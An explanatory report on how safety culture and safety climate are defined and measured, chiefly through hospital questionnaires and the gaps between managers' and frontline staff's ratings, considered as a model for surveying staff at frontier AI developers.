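# Measuring safety culture inside AI developers when leaders and staff see risk differently

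## What are safety culture and safety climate, and what can leaders and staff disagree about?

Safety culture is the shared values, habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger. Safety climate is what its staff say, at one point in time, about how it treats safety. Researchers measure the climate with questionnaires and hope to learn about the culture from the answers. Hospitals have run such surveys for more than twenty years, and their managers usually rate safety higher than the nurses and doctors who treat patients do. Companies that build the most capable AI systems could run the same kind of survey. It is unclear whether they would find the same gap, because some of the people who sound most worried about AI in public are in charge of building it.

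### Where the two terms came from

The term "safety culture" first appeared in a report on the Chernobyl nuclear accident. After a reactor there exploded during a test on 26 April 1986, Soviet experts explained the accident to foreign colleagues at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. The agency's safety advisers then wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), in which they saw a "need for a 'nuclear safety culture' in all operating nuclear power plants" (quoted in van Nunen, Reniers and Ponnet, *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach*, 2022).

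The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) first defined the term. In it, the same advisory group described safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which make sure that safety issues at a nuclear plant are treated as an overriding priority and receive "the attention warranted by their significance". The group divided this into a framework, for which management is responsible, and the attitude of staff at all levels in responding to it. It admitted that attitudes are intangible but argued that they leave tangible traces. It expected everyone in the industry to respond to the general description with "But this is what we do already", so it listed many of these traces.

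The advisers also changed their minds about whose culture had failed. In 1986 they had relied on the Soviet account, which blamed the operators almost entirely. In a later review, the IAEA group accepted that some of the "violations" on its original list had not broken any rule. It also noted that nobody had corrected a control rod fault discovered at another Soviet plant in 1983, which probably helped to destroy the reactor. The group still thought the operators had acted badly, but it now found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. The term therefore applies to designers and regulators as well as operators.

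"Safety climate" is the older term, and it comes from research in factories. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published a study of 20 Israeli industrial firms in steel, food processing, chemicals and textiles. He asked 400 workers 40 questions on topics such as management's attitude to safety, the standing of the safety officer, and whether working safely helped a person get promoted. Zohar defined safety climate as a "molar and unified set of cognitions" about the safety side of the organisation (quoted in Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016, *Safety Climate in Organizations*), meaning workers' overall picture of safety at their firm. Workers in the same firm tended to agree on that picture, and firms with a better climate tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. Because this correlation relies on inspectors' opinions, it is weaker evidence than a correlation with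 accidents would be.

### What a questionnaire can reach

Culture is hard to survey, and the usual explanation starts with Edgar Schein, an organisational theorist who divided culture into three layers. The US National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) relies on his work. The surface layer consists of artifacts, such as the dress code, the way people talk to each other, and what is rewarded or punished. The middle layer is the values that the organisation professes in mission statements and written policies. The deepest layer is shared assumptions about how the organisation copes when something serious happens, which members take so much for granted that they cannot easily put them into words.

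A questionnaire can only collect what people can put into words. Suppose everyone at a company assumes, without ever having discussed it, that an announced launch date will not move. No one would list that as a value, and an employee could sincerely agree that "safety comes first here" yet never consider asking for a delay. A good survey may pick up signs of the assumption, such as many people reporting that testing is cut short before launches. To confirm it, someone would have to interview staff, sit in on meetings and check what happened to past launch dates.

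For this reason, Griffin and Curcuruto call a climate survey a "snapshot" that indicates the underlying culture. The National Academies committee is more critical, holding that surveys represent culture only at a surface level and at one moment. It repeats an earlier Academies verdict that the resulting numbers are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". On this view, a survey is worth running mainly for the conversations it starts between managers and staff.

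*Measuring Safety Culture is like measuring a bowl of spaghetti and meatballs*, from the Construction Safety Research Alliance in Colorado, offers a more everyday version. The meatballs are what people do for safety, which anyone can count. The spaghetti is what they think, which requires a climate survey. The sauce is what they feel, which requires long observation on site and is often impractical to measure. The researchers advise measuring the ingredients separately and never adding them up into one "culture" score.

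Ireland's Health and Safety Authority notes in *Safety Culture* that people often use "safety culture" and "safety climate" as synonyms. Griffin and Curcuruto observe that many studies of "safety culture" in fact used climate questionnaires. When a hospital announces the results of its safety culture survey, it is nearly always reporting on climate. Van Nunen and colleagues find that, after decades of research, the field still doesn't agree on what safety culture is, and some researchers doubt that it can be measured at all.

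Researchers usually reserve "climate" for perceptions that people share. If a company's executives give one account of safety and its engineers give another, then strictly speaking the company has two safety climates, and an average across both groups doesn't accurately describe either one.

### Who works at a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Job titles differ between companies, but the main groups are roughly these.

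| Group | What they do | What they see at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Set strategy, raise money, decide when to release a model | Budgets, rivals, talks with governments; test results mostly in summary |
| Research managers | Divide people and computing time between projects, set deadlines | Pressure from above and complaints from below |
| Training engineers | Build and run the process that produces a model | Odd behaviour during training; shortcuts under time pressure |
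| Safety and security teams | Test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards, guard the models against theft | Raw test results, and whether anyone acted on them |
| Product staff | Turn a model into a service and keep it running | Misuse, customer complaints, the rush before a launch |
| Contractors | Rate a model's answers, write training examples, try to provoke bad behaviour | A narrow slice of the work, often through another firm |

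The frontline staff are the people who train, test, secure and deploy the models, whichever row they fall in. They correspond roughly to the nurses and doctors in a hospital. But unlike a nurse, who can see the patient, an engineer who trains a model will probably never meet anyone it harms, and the largest harms people fear from AI have not happened. Rank is a poor guide to who does what, since a research manager may still write code and a celebrated scientist may manage nobody.

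Several of these companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published safety frameworks, which are rules for testing their models for severe risks and acting on the results. A framework typically lists dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and sets the level of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it goes further. In Schein's terms, the framework is a professed value. Executives approve it, but the testers are the ones who know whether the tests covered the final model or an earlier version, and whether anyone read the results before the launch.

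### Three things to disagree about

Leaders and staff can disagree about at least three things that people conflate in everyday talk about being "worried about safety". A *hazard belief* is a person's view of how dangerous the technology itself is. A *climate perception* is a person's view of how well the organisation handles that danger. *Psychological safety* is a person's belief that they can raise a concern or admit an error without being punished or humiliated.

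Ruth and Daniel are hypothetical employees of an AI company. Ruth, the head of research, thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill a great many people within the next decade, and she tells journalists so. She also thinks her company is careful, because last spring she was in the meeting that delayed a release by a month after a bad test result. Daniel, who trains the models, thinks the talk of catastrophe is science fiction. He also thinks the company is sloppy, because he has seen testing time shrink from three weeks to four days and knows of one safeguard that went live half-finished.

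If Ruth and Daniel are both asked "Are you worried about safety here?", both may well answer yes. The survey would record agreement, even though they disagree about both the technology and the company. Separate questions would show that only Ruth is worried about the technology and only Daniel is worried about the company.

Researchers faced this problem long before AI. Zohar's own questionnaire included questions about the level of risk at the workplace alongside those about management, and many later surveys also mixed the two. Griffin and Curcuruto insist on separating climate perceptions from a person's appraisal of risk. They cite a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke, which pooled earlier studies and found that questionnaires limited to perceptions of the organisation tended to predict accidents better than those that also covered risk.

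In a hospital the mixture does limited damage, because nobody on a ward disputes that the wrong dose can kill. Staff at AI developers, however, may disagree about whether the worst dangers are real at all, and this can affect their answers to questions that seem to be about the company alone. Under the nuclear advisers' definition, safety issues should get the attention they *warrant*, which depends on how dangerous one takes them to be. Four days of testing may look generous to someone who regards the model as a clever autocomplete and reckless to someone who fears a pandemic. So the two beliefs are separable, as Ruth and Daniel show, but not independent. Questions about observable events, such as "Did the last release go ahead before the tests were finished?", help somewhat, since people with very different fears can give the same answer. But answers about whether the company "does enough"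 will always depend partly on how dangerous people think the technology is.

Psychological safety is different again, because it concerns the people around the respondent. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), the organisational scholar Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company and defined psychological safety as a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". She meant small, ordinary risks, such as asking for help, admitting a mistake or disagreeing aloud. In earlier work, two nurses from different teams in the same hospital had given her contrasting accounts of how their teams treated mistakes. One said "You get put on trial!", while the other said that mistakes with toxic drugs are serious, so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager".

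Edmondson distinguishes this from team cohesion, because cohesion can make members less willing to disagree. Colleagues at an AI company who like one another and believe in the same mission may still find it hard to object to a launch.

We can't tell from Daniel's low opinion of his company whether he feels psychologically safe there. He may complain about the four days at every team meeting and suffer nothing for it, or he may have decided to keep quiet. If he has kept quiet, Ruth could go on believing that the company is careful simply because nobody has told her otherwise.

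In practice, psychological safety and safety climate overlap. Sexton (2025), in *Psychological Safety Culture Survey*, describes a six-question hospital scale for psychological safety that takes three questions from an existing teamwork scale and three from an existing safety climate scale. One of the six questions is whether management would act on the respondent's suggestions about quality, but a person can feel free to make a suggestion and still expect nothing to come of it. It is clearer to count fear of the consequences of speaking up under psychological safety, and the expectation that nobody will act as a climate perception.

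Edmondson's questions are about "this team", so respondents at different levels answer about different teams. An executive who agrees that it is safe to take a risk on this team is describing the other executives. That answer doesn't show whether an engineer three levels down would dare to report a failed test.

### The perception gap and its sign

A perception gap is the leaders' score minus the staff's score on the same question. It is positive when leaders rate safety more favorably than staff do. If 80% of executives and 55% of engineers agree that "this company finishes its safety tests before it releases a model", the gap is +25 percentage points. Positive gaps are commonly found in hospitals. If 50% of executives and 70% of engineers agreed, the gap would be −20 points. This is called a reverse gap, because leaders rate safety less favorably than staff do.

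The subtraction only works if a higher score always means better safety. For some questions, such as the one in Sexton's survey about whether "it is difficult to speak up", disagreeing is the favourable answer. Some surveys report the share of answers that suggest *weak* safety. In those surveys, if leaders have a more favourable view than staff, the result will be negative unless the order of subtraction is reversed.

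The sign of the gap has no meaning for beliefs about hazards, because thinking AI is more dangerous doesn't mean giving a worse account of the company. A chief executive who fears the technology more than the engineers do is therefore not an example of a reverse gap. Ruth is more frightened of AI than Daniel is, but the gap between them is positive on any question about how their company behaves.

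## How do hospitals measure safety climate?

Hospitals give their staff a few dozen short statements about the workplace and ask how far they agree with each one. The answers are then added up by ward, by job or for the whole hospital. Three questionnaires recur in the research: the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire from the University of Texas, the US government's Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, and Patient Safety Climate in Healthcare Organizations, which this section calls the Stanford survey. They ask about many of the same things but score the answers differently, so the same answers can look reassuring on one and worrying on another.

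### What the questionnaires contain

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire grew out of a survey of airline crews about teamwork, leadership and speaking up, which researchers wrote after finding that most airline accidents involved breakdowns in how crews worked together. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006), in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, kept the quarter of its questions that worked in medicine and drafted more than 100 new ones with the help of health workers. The final form has 60 questions on one double-sided page and takes 10 to 15 minutes. Thirty of the questions make up six scales: teamwork climate, safety climate, job satisfaction, stress recognition, perceptions of management, and working conditions. The safety climate scale has seven statements, including "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient" and "In this unit, it is difficult to discuss errors". *Hospital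 work environments affect the patient safety climate* lists all seven. Anyone who has worked in the unit for at least a month can answer, from senior doctors to ward clerks.

The US survey belongs to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which released it in 2004 and replaced it with version 2.0 in 2019. The official guide, Sorra, Yount and colleagues' *AHRQ Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Version 2.0* (2019), describes a form of 40 questions. Six are about the respondent, one is an overall safety rating for the unit, and one is the number of safety events the respondent has reported. The other 32 fall into ten groups of two to four:

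- teamwork
- staffing and work pace
- organisational learning
- response to error
- support for safety from supervisors
- support for safety from hospital management
- communication about error
- communication openness
- reporting of safety events
- handoffs, where one shift or unit passes patients to another

One statement in the survey is "In this unit, staff feel like their mistakes are held against them". Another is that management's actions show that patient safety is a top priority. Hospitals can survey all their staff or a sample, and the respondents include receptionists and cleaners as well as nurses and doctors. Version 2.0 of the survey also lets people answer "Does not apply or Don't know", so a cleaner doesn't have to guess about handoffs.

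The Stanford survey is based on research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Singer, Meterko and colleagues (2007) developed a 38-question paper form with nine dimensions, which Alsalem, Bowie and Morrison (2018) list in *Assessing safety climate in acute hospital settings*. Three concern the whole organisation: senior managers' engagement, resources for safety, and the overall emphasis on safety. Two concern the unit: its safety norms, and its recognition of and support for safety efforts. The other four are fear of shame, fear of blame, learning, and the provision of safe care. One statement is "I have enough time to complete patient care tasks safely", as quoted in *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*. One question about shame is whether asking for help is a sign of incompetence. A later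 form has 42 questions and adds a scale for psychological safety.

The Stanford researchers also took unusual care to include leaders. For *Patient Safety Climate in 92 US Hospitals*, they sent the survey to every senior manager and physician but only 10% of other workers. A hospital has so few senior managers that a 10% sample might have included one or none.

### How one set of answers gives three scores

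Suppose ten people on a ward respond to the invented statement "On this ward, we stop and check when something looks wrong". Two strongly agree, four agree, two are neutral, one disagrees and one strongly disagrees.

The US survey reports *percent positive*, the share of answers favourable to safety, which here is six out of ten, or 60%. The Stanford survey reports *percent problematic response*, the share of answers that suggest weak safety, which here is two out of ten, or 20%. Users of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire often report a mean instead, scoring answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Here the mean is (5+5+4+4+4+4+3+3+2+1) ÷ 10 = 3.5. Many then convert this to a 0 to 100 scale by subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25, which gives 62.5. For an unfavourable statement, such as "it is difficult to discuss errors", all three methods reverse the answers first.

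Each score discards something. Percent positive treats a neutral answer and a furious one alike, so the four people who did not agree could all be undecided or could all think the ward is dangerous. Percent problematic makes the opposite choice and would still be 20% if the other eight people were all neutral. The mean uses every answer, but very different wards can share it:

| Ward | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Percent positive | Percent problematic | Mean (0–100) |
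|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 20% | 3.5 (62.5) |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 3.5 (62.5) |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 40% | 3.5 (62.5) |

Ward A is the ward in the example. Staff on ward B have no complaints but aren't enthusiastic, and staff on ward C are divided into two groups with opposing views. The means don't distinguish the three wards, and percent positive doesn't distinguish A from C.

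None of the scores shows who gave which answer, so a reader couldn't tell if the two unhappy people on ward A were the only two who work nights. The US rules also exclude "don't know" answers from the percentage, so ward A would still score 60% if another five people had given that answer.

The same survey can suggest a positive safety climate when scored by its mean and a weak one when scored by its share of problematic answers. Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Safety climate in hospitals*, surveyed 713 Austrian nurses and midwives with a related 19-question form. The overall mean was 4.09 out of 5, which they called positive. But on 13 of the 19 questions, more than 10% of answers were problematic, which they treat as a sign of a weak climate. The worst result was on whether management avoids knowingly compromising safety for productivity. The mean was 3.44, on the favourable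 side of neutral, yet 32.9% of the answers were problematic and 21.9% of respondents gave no usable answer.

Hospitals lose more detail when they combine questions. The US survey scores each group of questions by averaging their percent positive scores. In the guide's example, teamwork scores 70% because its three questions scored 71%, 64% and 75%. *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, by Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues, reports a pilot of version 2.0 of the survey. In the questions on management support, 83% of respondents agreed that management's actions show safety to be a top priority, but 55% disagreed that management seems interested in safety only after something has gone wrong. The combined score was 68%, which doesn't show the 28-point difference between those two questions.

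### How the designers tested the questions

Designers usually check that people who answer one question in a scale favourably tend to answer the others favourably too. They commonly measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and a customary pass mark of 0.70. They also use factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and check whether these match the groups they intended.

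| Questionnaire | Answers used in the test | Response rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Attitudes Questionnaire | 10,843, from 203 clinical areas in three countries | 67% | 0.90 overall (a statistic similar to alpha) |
| US survey, version 2.0 | 4,345, from 25 hospitals | 38% | Alpha 0.67 to 0.89 by group |
| Stanford survey | 21,496, from 105 hospitals | 51% | Alpha 0.50 to 0.89 by scale |

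Sexton and colleagues started with 40 questions in six scales and removed the weakest until the fit was satisfactory, which left 30. They chose the questions and judged the fit using the same answers, so the good fit is partly a result of that selection. Singer and colleagues used a stricter test in which they split their respondents at random, built the scales from one part and checked them on the other.

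The US survey had the most thorough preparation. Its developers, at the research company Westat, interviewed 56 hospital workers about how they understood the draft questions. In 2017 they also ran an experiment in 44 hospitals, randomly giving staff in the same units either the old version or a draft of the new one. Scores on the draft were 17 percentage points higher on average. Because the assignment was random, this difference must have come almost entirely from the questionnaire, not the hospitals. The developers restored some of the old wording and tested the survey again in 25 hospitals. Most comparable questions still scored higher than with the old version, by seven points on average, and a few scored lower.

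Seventeen points is a large difference. If managers and nurses answered differently worded questions, a gap of that size between them might show nothing about safety.

### When individual answers can be averaged

A unit's climate has to be shared, and an average alone doesn't show whether it is. Ginsburg and Gilin Oore (2016) describe two conditions that researchers usually require before treating the average of a unit's answers as its climate: people within the unit must largely agree, and units must differ from one another.

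Researchers commonly measure agreement with a statistic called r<sub>wg</sub>. To calculate it for a single question, they divide the variance of the actual answers by the variance that random answers would produce (2 on a five-point scale), then subtract the result from 1. A value of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers count negative values as 0. The usual threshold is about 0.70, a convention with no deep justification.

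Of the three invented wards, ward B scores 0.86, so 3.5 fairly describes a lukewarm view that its staff share. Ward A scores 0.19 and ward C scores 0. Their staff do not have a common climate on this question, and reporting the spread of answers would be more accurate. In practice, researchers use a version of the formula that covers a whole scale, which usually gives higher figures.

The *intraclass correlation* measures differences between units. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between units rather than between people in the same unit. If it is zero, knowing someone's unit doesn't help predict their answers. Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, calculated it for the original US survey from 50,513 people in 2,267 units and 331 hospitals. The average across questions was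 0.10 for units (range 0.06 to 0.23) and 0.05 for hospitals (range 0.02 to 0.10). They took any value above 0.05 as a sign that the unit or hospital matters.

So the unit affects the answers, but about 90% of the variation is between colleagues on the same unit, which makes averages of only a few answers unreliable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* answers is *k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC), where ICC is the intraclass correlation. With an ICC of 0.10, an average of 22 answers, the typical number per unit in Sorra and Dyer's data, has a reliability of 0.71, while an average of five has a reliability of 0.36. The US guide allows hospitals to publish results for a group of five, which protects people's identities, but the score depends mostly on which five people answered.

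Clustering also makes large surveys less precise than their size suggests. Sorra and Dyer found an average "design effect" of 3.1 at unit level, which means that 3,100 answers from people grouped in units estimate the overall average about as precisely as 1,000 answers from unconnected people.

Hospital-wide averages can also hide differences between clinical areas. In the Texas data, one respondent in five found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from none in some clinical areas to half in others. Ginsburg, Gilin and colleagues (2009) found stronger agreement within units than within whole organisations in Canadian health care. Sexton and colleagues report more variation between clinical areas than within them. This is hard to reconcile with Sorra and Dyer's figures, but both studies support examining units before the hospital as a whole.

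### Criticisms and replies

The most persistent complaint is that the survey questions do not group into the intended dimensions when other researchers test them. Ginsburg and colleagues tested a modified Stanford survey on 11,586 Canadian staff. The intended structure did not fit, and they could find only two reliable dimensions. They concluded that the field had not met strict requirements for sound measurement. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in surgical environments*, gave the original US survey to operating theatre staff in Norway and got better results when they merged two of its 12 dimensions. *Patient safety culture assessment in five public hospitals of Sichuan Province* describes a Chinese adaptation with nine dimensions, where version 2.0 of the US survey has ten.

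Some studies with larger samples support the structure of these questionnaires. Sorra and Dyer found that the 12 dimensions of the original US survey were broadly sound at every level of analysis, and *Validation study of the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ) in public hospitals* found an acceptable fit for the Texas questionnaire in 27 Chinese hospitals. These results don't show that the structure will hold in a new setting, so anyone who uses the questions in another industry should expect to test them again.

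The staffing questions in the US survey had an alpha of 0.62 in Sorra and Dyer's data and 0.67 in version 2.0, both below the pass mark. The developers kept them each time because staffing matters to patients. That is reasonable, since a ward can have enough nurses and still rely too heavily on temporary ones, but it is also an argument for reading the four answers separately rather than averaging them.

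Some scales also overlap so much that they may not measure separate things. Sorra and Dyer suggest that correlations between scales should stay below 0.80. In the pilot of version 2.0, hospitals' scores for communication openness and for response to error correlated at 0.87. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 hospitals, but a hospital that does badly on both scales may have one problem rather than two.

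Ceiling effects are also a concern. If nearly everyone agrees with a statement, the answers can't distinguish a good ward from an excellent one or show improvement. The developers of the US survey check for questions with more than 90% favourable answers, and found none in either version. In the version 2.0 pilot, favourable answers ranged from 40% to 88%, with the highest figure, close to the limit, for working together as an effective team. These results address the concern for hospitals taken together, but are less reassuring for an individual hospital that already scores well.

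Alsalem and colleagues reviewed five hospital questionnaires, including these three, and found gaps that are harder to defend. None of the questionnaires' developers had reported a test-retest check, in which the same people answer twice within a short time to show how much scores move when nothing has changed. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a rise from 62% to 66% is progress or noise. The developers had compared scores with an outside measure, such as medication errors, for only one of the five, a nine-question scale for nurses. Any comparison between managers and nurses also assumes that the scales work the same way across job categories, which Sexton and colleagues acknowledge they could not check for theirs.

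### Is the US survey still running in 2026?

AHRQ still offers the survey and collects results from hospitals that choose to share them. AHRQ's *SOPS® Hospital Survey* page recommends version 2.0, although version 1.0 remains available. ("SOPS" stands for Surveys on Patient Safety Culture.) The comparison database opens about every two years. The latest window ran from 1 to 19 June 2026 and accepted only version 2.0 results, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), a notice from a Californian hospital association. AHRQ (2026) applied in January to reinstate its federal permission to collect the data, and the form in AHRQ's *Data Use Agreement* (2026) shows approval until 28 February 2029.

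Fewer people submit data than AHRQ once expected, so it cut its estimate from 340 to 165 to match the actual number in 2024. One person can submit for several hospitals, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* lists a 2024 report covering 445 hospitals and more than 280,000 staff. Because hospitals volunteer, AHRQ warns that the figures do not represent all US hospitals. The database average therefore lets a hospital compare itself only with other participating hospitals.

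## How differently do hospital managers and frontline staff see safety?

Hospital managers usually rate safety more favourably than frontline staff do, but the difference is modest on average. Across 92 US hospitals, frontline staff each gave about two more unfavourable answers than managers on a 38-question form. The gap is far wider on some subjects than on others, and it almost disappears between senior and frontline doctors. Views also differ between professions and between departments, and some of these differences are larger than the one between ranks.

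### The gap between ranks

In an early comparison in 2001, the Stanford researchers surveyed 6,312 people at 15 hospitals, mostly in northern California, that had joined a patient safety consortium. Of these people, 2,989 (47%) replied, but only a third of the doctors did. About 18% of the answers were problematic. Senior managers (department heads and above) gave fewer problematic answers than frontline workers, by as much as 15 percentage points on single questions. Managers gave more problematic answers on only one question, about whether telling others about one's mistakes is embarrassing.

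The team surveyed 12 of these hospitals again about 13 months later, with a response rate of 45%. *Developing Best Practices for Patient Safety*, Baker, Singer and colleagues' final report on a grant that ran from 2000 to 2004, found that the gap had grown from 3.3 to 4.7 points. Between the two surveys, the hospitals were running safety projects and discussing their results with the researchers. The overall share of problematic answers hardly moved, so a hospital that tracked only its average would have missed the change. The team acknowledged that two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

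For the later national study *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008) collected 18,361 responses from 92 hospitals between March 2004 and May 2005, a response rate of 52%. Frontline workers' answers were an estimated 4.8 points more problematic than senior managers', or 1.4 times as problematic. Supervisors' answers were an estimated 3.1 points more problematic than senior managers', so they were closer to frontline workers' answers than to senior managers'.

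AHRQ's *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level* reports that, before adjustment, 12.4% of senior managers' answers were unfavourable, compared with 17.6% of frontline staff's. That is roughly five of the 38 questions for a typical senior manager and seven for a typical frontline worker. Hospitals with the widest gaps also tended to have the worst climates, partly because frontline staff far outnumber senior managers, so when they are unhappy the hospital's average falls and its gap widens.

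Even the managers' more favourable answers look poor compared with those of naval aviators. *Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (Gaba, Singer and colleagues, 2003) compared staff at the 15 Californian hospitals with US naval aviators from 226 squadrons, using 23 closely matched questions. Of the aviators' answers, 5.6% were problematic, compared with 17.5% of the hospital staff's. This 12-point difference is more than twice the gap between ranks inside a typical hospital. In emergency departments, operating rooms and other high-hazard areas, 20.9% of answers were problematic.

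Uneven response rates weaken the naval comparison. According to APSF (2003), a US anaesthesia safety foundation, 85% of the naval personnel replied, but only about half of the hospital staff did. Aviators may also feel more pressure than nurses to give the answers their superiors want, so the true difference could be smaller.

### Where the gap is widest and where it closes

In the 92 hospitals, senior managers had the more favourable view on seven of the eight dimensions that the researchers scored. AHRQ's summary gives figures for three subjects:

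| Subject | Senior managers, % problematic | Frontline staff, % problematic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame or punishment for a mistake | 18.8 | 33.8 | 15.0 |
| Safety norms in the unit | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| Having met at least one instance of unsafe care | about 30 | about 30 | close to 0 |

In percentage points, the gap between managers and frontline staff is three times as large on blame as on norms. The ratio is about the same on both, with frontline staff giving nearly twice as many problematic answers as managers. The gap in points is smaller on norms because very few respondents gave problematic answers about them.

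More surprisingly, the last row shows that senior managers, supervisors and frontline staff were about equally likely to have come across unsafe care, so the managers were not simply unaware of it. They differed from their staff mainly over how the hospital treats people who make mistakes. This fits the idea that managers and staff answer questions about specific events more similarly than questions about how an organisation behaves, but one survey can't establish it.

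Managers also tend to rate management more highly than frontline staff do. *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture*, a study of long-term and acute care, used questions from the original US survey. Managers gave an average of 3.91 out of 5 to the statement that hospital management provides a work climate that promotes safety, while practical nurses gave it 3.21. On whether "my manager" seriously considers staff suggestions, the averages were 4.26 and 3.48. Only 23 managers took part, and they were partly rating their own work. The two groups were also rating different people on the second question, because a manager's own manager is someone more senior.

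### Managers who still treat patients

The US average combines two very different gaps. AHRQ's summary separates nurses from physicians:

| Profession | Senior managers, % problematic | Frontline staff, % problematic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 11.5 | 19.1 | 7.6 |
| Physicians | 16.1 | 17.0 | 0.9 |

Nurses in senior management described safety much more positively than nurses on the wards did, while physicians' accounts differed little by rank. As a result, nurses were more negative than physicians on the wards but more positive in senior management.

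The researchers suggest that this is because most physician-managers still treat patients, while most other senior managers stop working at the bedside when promoted. The explanation is plausible but untested here, since physicians and nurses also differ in training, pay and standing. If it is right, a research manager who still trains models at an AI developer should resemble the physician-manager more than the nurse executive. A survey that grouped research managers and executives together as "leadership" could then average a small gap with a large one.

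The Austrian survey of nurses and midwives excluded anyone without direct patient contact, so it partly tests whether the gap remains among managers who still see patients. Glarcher and colleagues found that the 110 respondents in managerial posts scored 4.22 out of 5 and the 582 others 4.07. This difference of 0.29 standard deviations puts the average manager above about 61% of the non-managers. The gap was small, and smaller than the one between women (4.13) and men (3.92) in the same survey. Some of it may reflect age rather than rank, because respondents over 50 scored higher than those under 30 and managers are probably older than average. The response rate was only 19%.

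The gap between managers and frontline staff is clearer in nursing homes. *Safety Climate in Nursing Homes* (Quach, Kazis and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 56 homes run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which received 1,316 responses. It compares senior managers with licensed nurses, nursing assistants, and clinicians and specialists. Senior managers gave more favourable ratings than each of the other groups to the home as a whole and to how co-workers deal with one another over safety. The differences were between a third and a half of a standard deviation after adjustment for job tenure, shift and working hours. That would place the average manager above roughly 63% to 69% of direct care staff. The three care groups gave similar ratings on both subjects, so the division here followed rank rather than profession. Only 26% of those surveyed responded, so the exact size of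 the gap is uncertain.

### Results that do not fit

The clearest apparent exception comes from six public hospitals in Shanghai, surveyed in 2013 with a modified Stanford survey. Three-quarters of the people surveyed replied, but only 47 of the 1,272 respondents counted as managers. The researchers used that label only for people in administrative offices, and counted managers with clinical duties among the physicians or nurses. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* gives these shares of problematic answers:

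| Subject | Managers | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for safety | 1.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| Fear of blame | 68.0% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Psychological safety | 11.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Learning from mistakes | 16.6% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Overall | 11.8% | 14.6% | 13.2% |

The table shows that managers were far more positive than clinicians about resources, but gave more problematic answers than clinicians did about psychological safety and learning.

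The managers' higher figure is fragile because it rests on only 47 people. One manager who answered every psychological safety question unfavourably would add about two points, so two such managers could account for the whole difference from physicians. The researchers also compared average scores, adjusting for hospital, sex, education and length of service, and found managers significantly more positive about psychological safety than everyone else, by 0.34 on a seven-point scale. Both results can be correct if most managers strongly agree that staff can speak freely and a few disagree. The adjusted analysis also compared managers with all other staff, not just physicians, and that group included technicians and others, 10.9% of whose answers on psychological safety were problematic. The Shanghai data therefore contain a few unhappy managers, which is weak evidence that managers as a group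 felt less safe.

A larger Chinese survey seems to have found a much smaller gap than the American one. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2018) reports 4,121 valid answers from 54 hospitals in Shanghai, Hubei and Gansu, a valid response rate of 86.7%. After adjustment for personal and hospital characteristics, 7.45% of managers' answers were problematic, compared with 7.89% for medical technicians, 8.83% for nurses and 10.19% for physicians.

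The gap between Chinese managers and physicians is 2.7 percentage points, a little over half the American gap between senior managers and frontline workers. But Chinese respondents gave fewer problematic answers overall, so the relative gap is similar in the two countries. Chinese physicians gave problematic answers 1.37 times as often as managers, compared with a ratio of 1.4 between American frontline workers and senior managers.

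Zhou and colleagues suggest one possible reason why managers and frontline workers scored similarly on many dimensions. Their managers included department directors, who in China are physicians and still treat patients, whereas the earlier Shanghai survey counted only administrators as managers. But the overall gap was almost the same in both surveys, which doesn't support this explanation. Managers' scores were 2.8 points better than physicians' and 1.4 points better than nurses' in the Shanghai survey, compared with 2.7 and 1.4 points better in the 54 hospitals. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys covered different hospitals and only the later figures are adjusted.

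Senior members of a profession can also have a more negative view of safety than their colleagues. In the same 54 hospitals, 37% of senior paediatricians' answers about resources for safety were problematic, compared with 14% for paediatric departments as a whole. In intensive care, 65% of the most senior physicians' answers about the provision of safe care were problematic, compared with 22% for intensive care staff generally. These senior groups must have been tiny, because only about 130 respondents came from paediatrics and about 150 from intensive care. China had a severe shortage of paediatricians at the time, which a senior paediatrician would have been well placed to notice.

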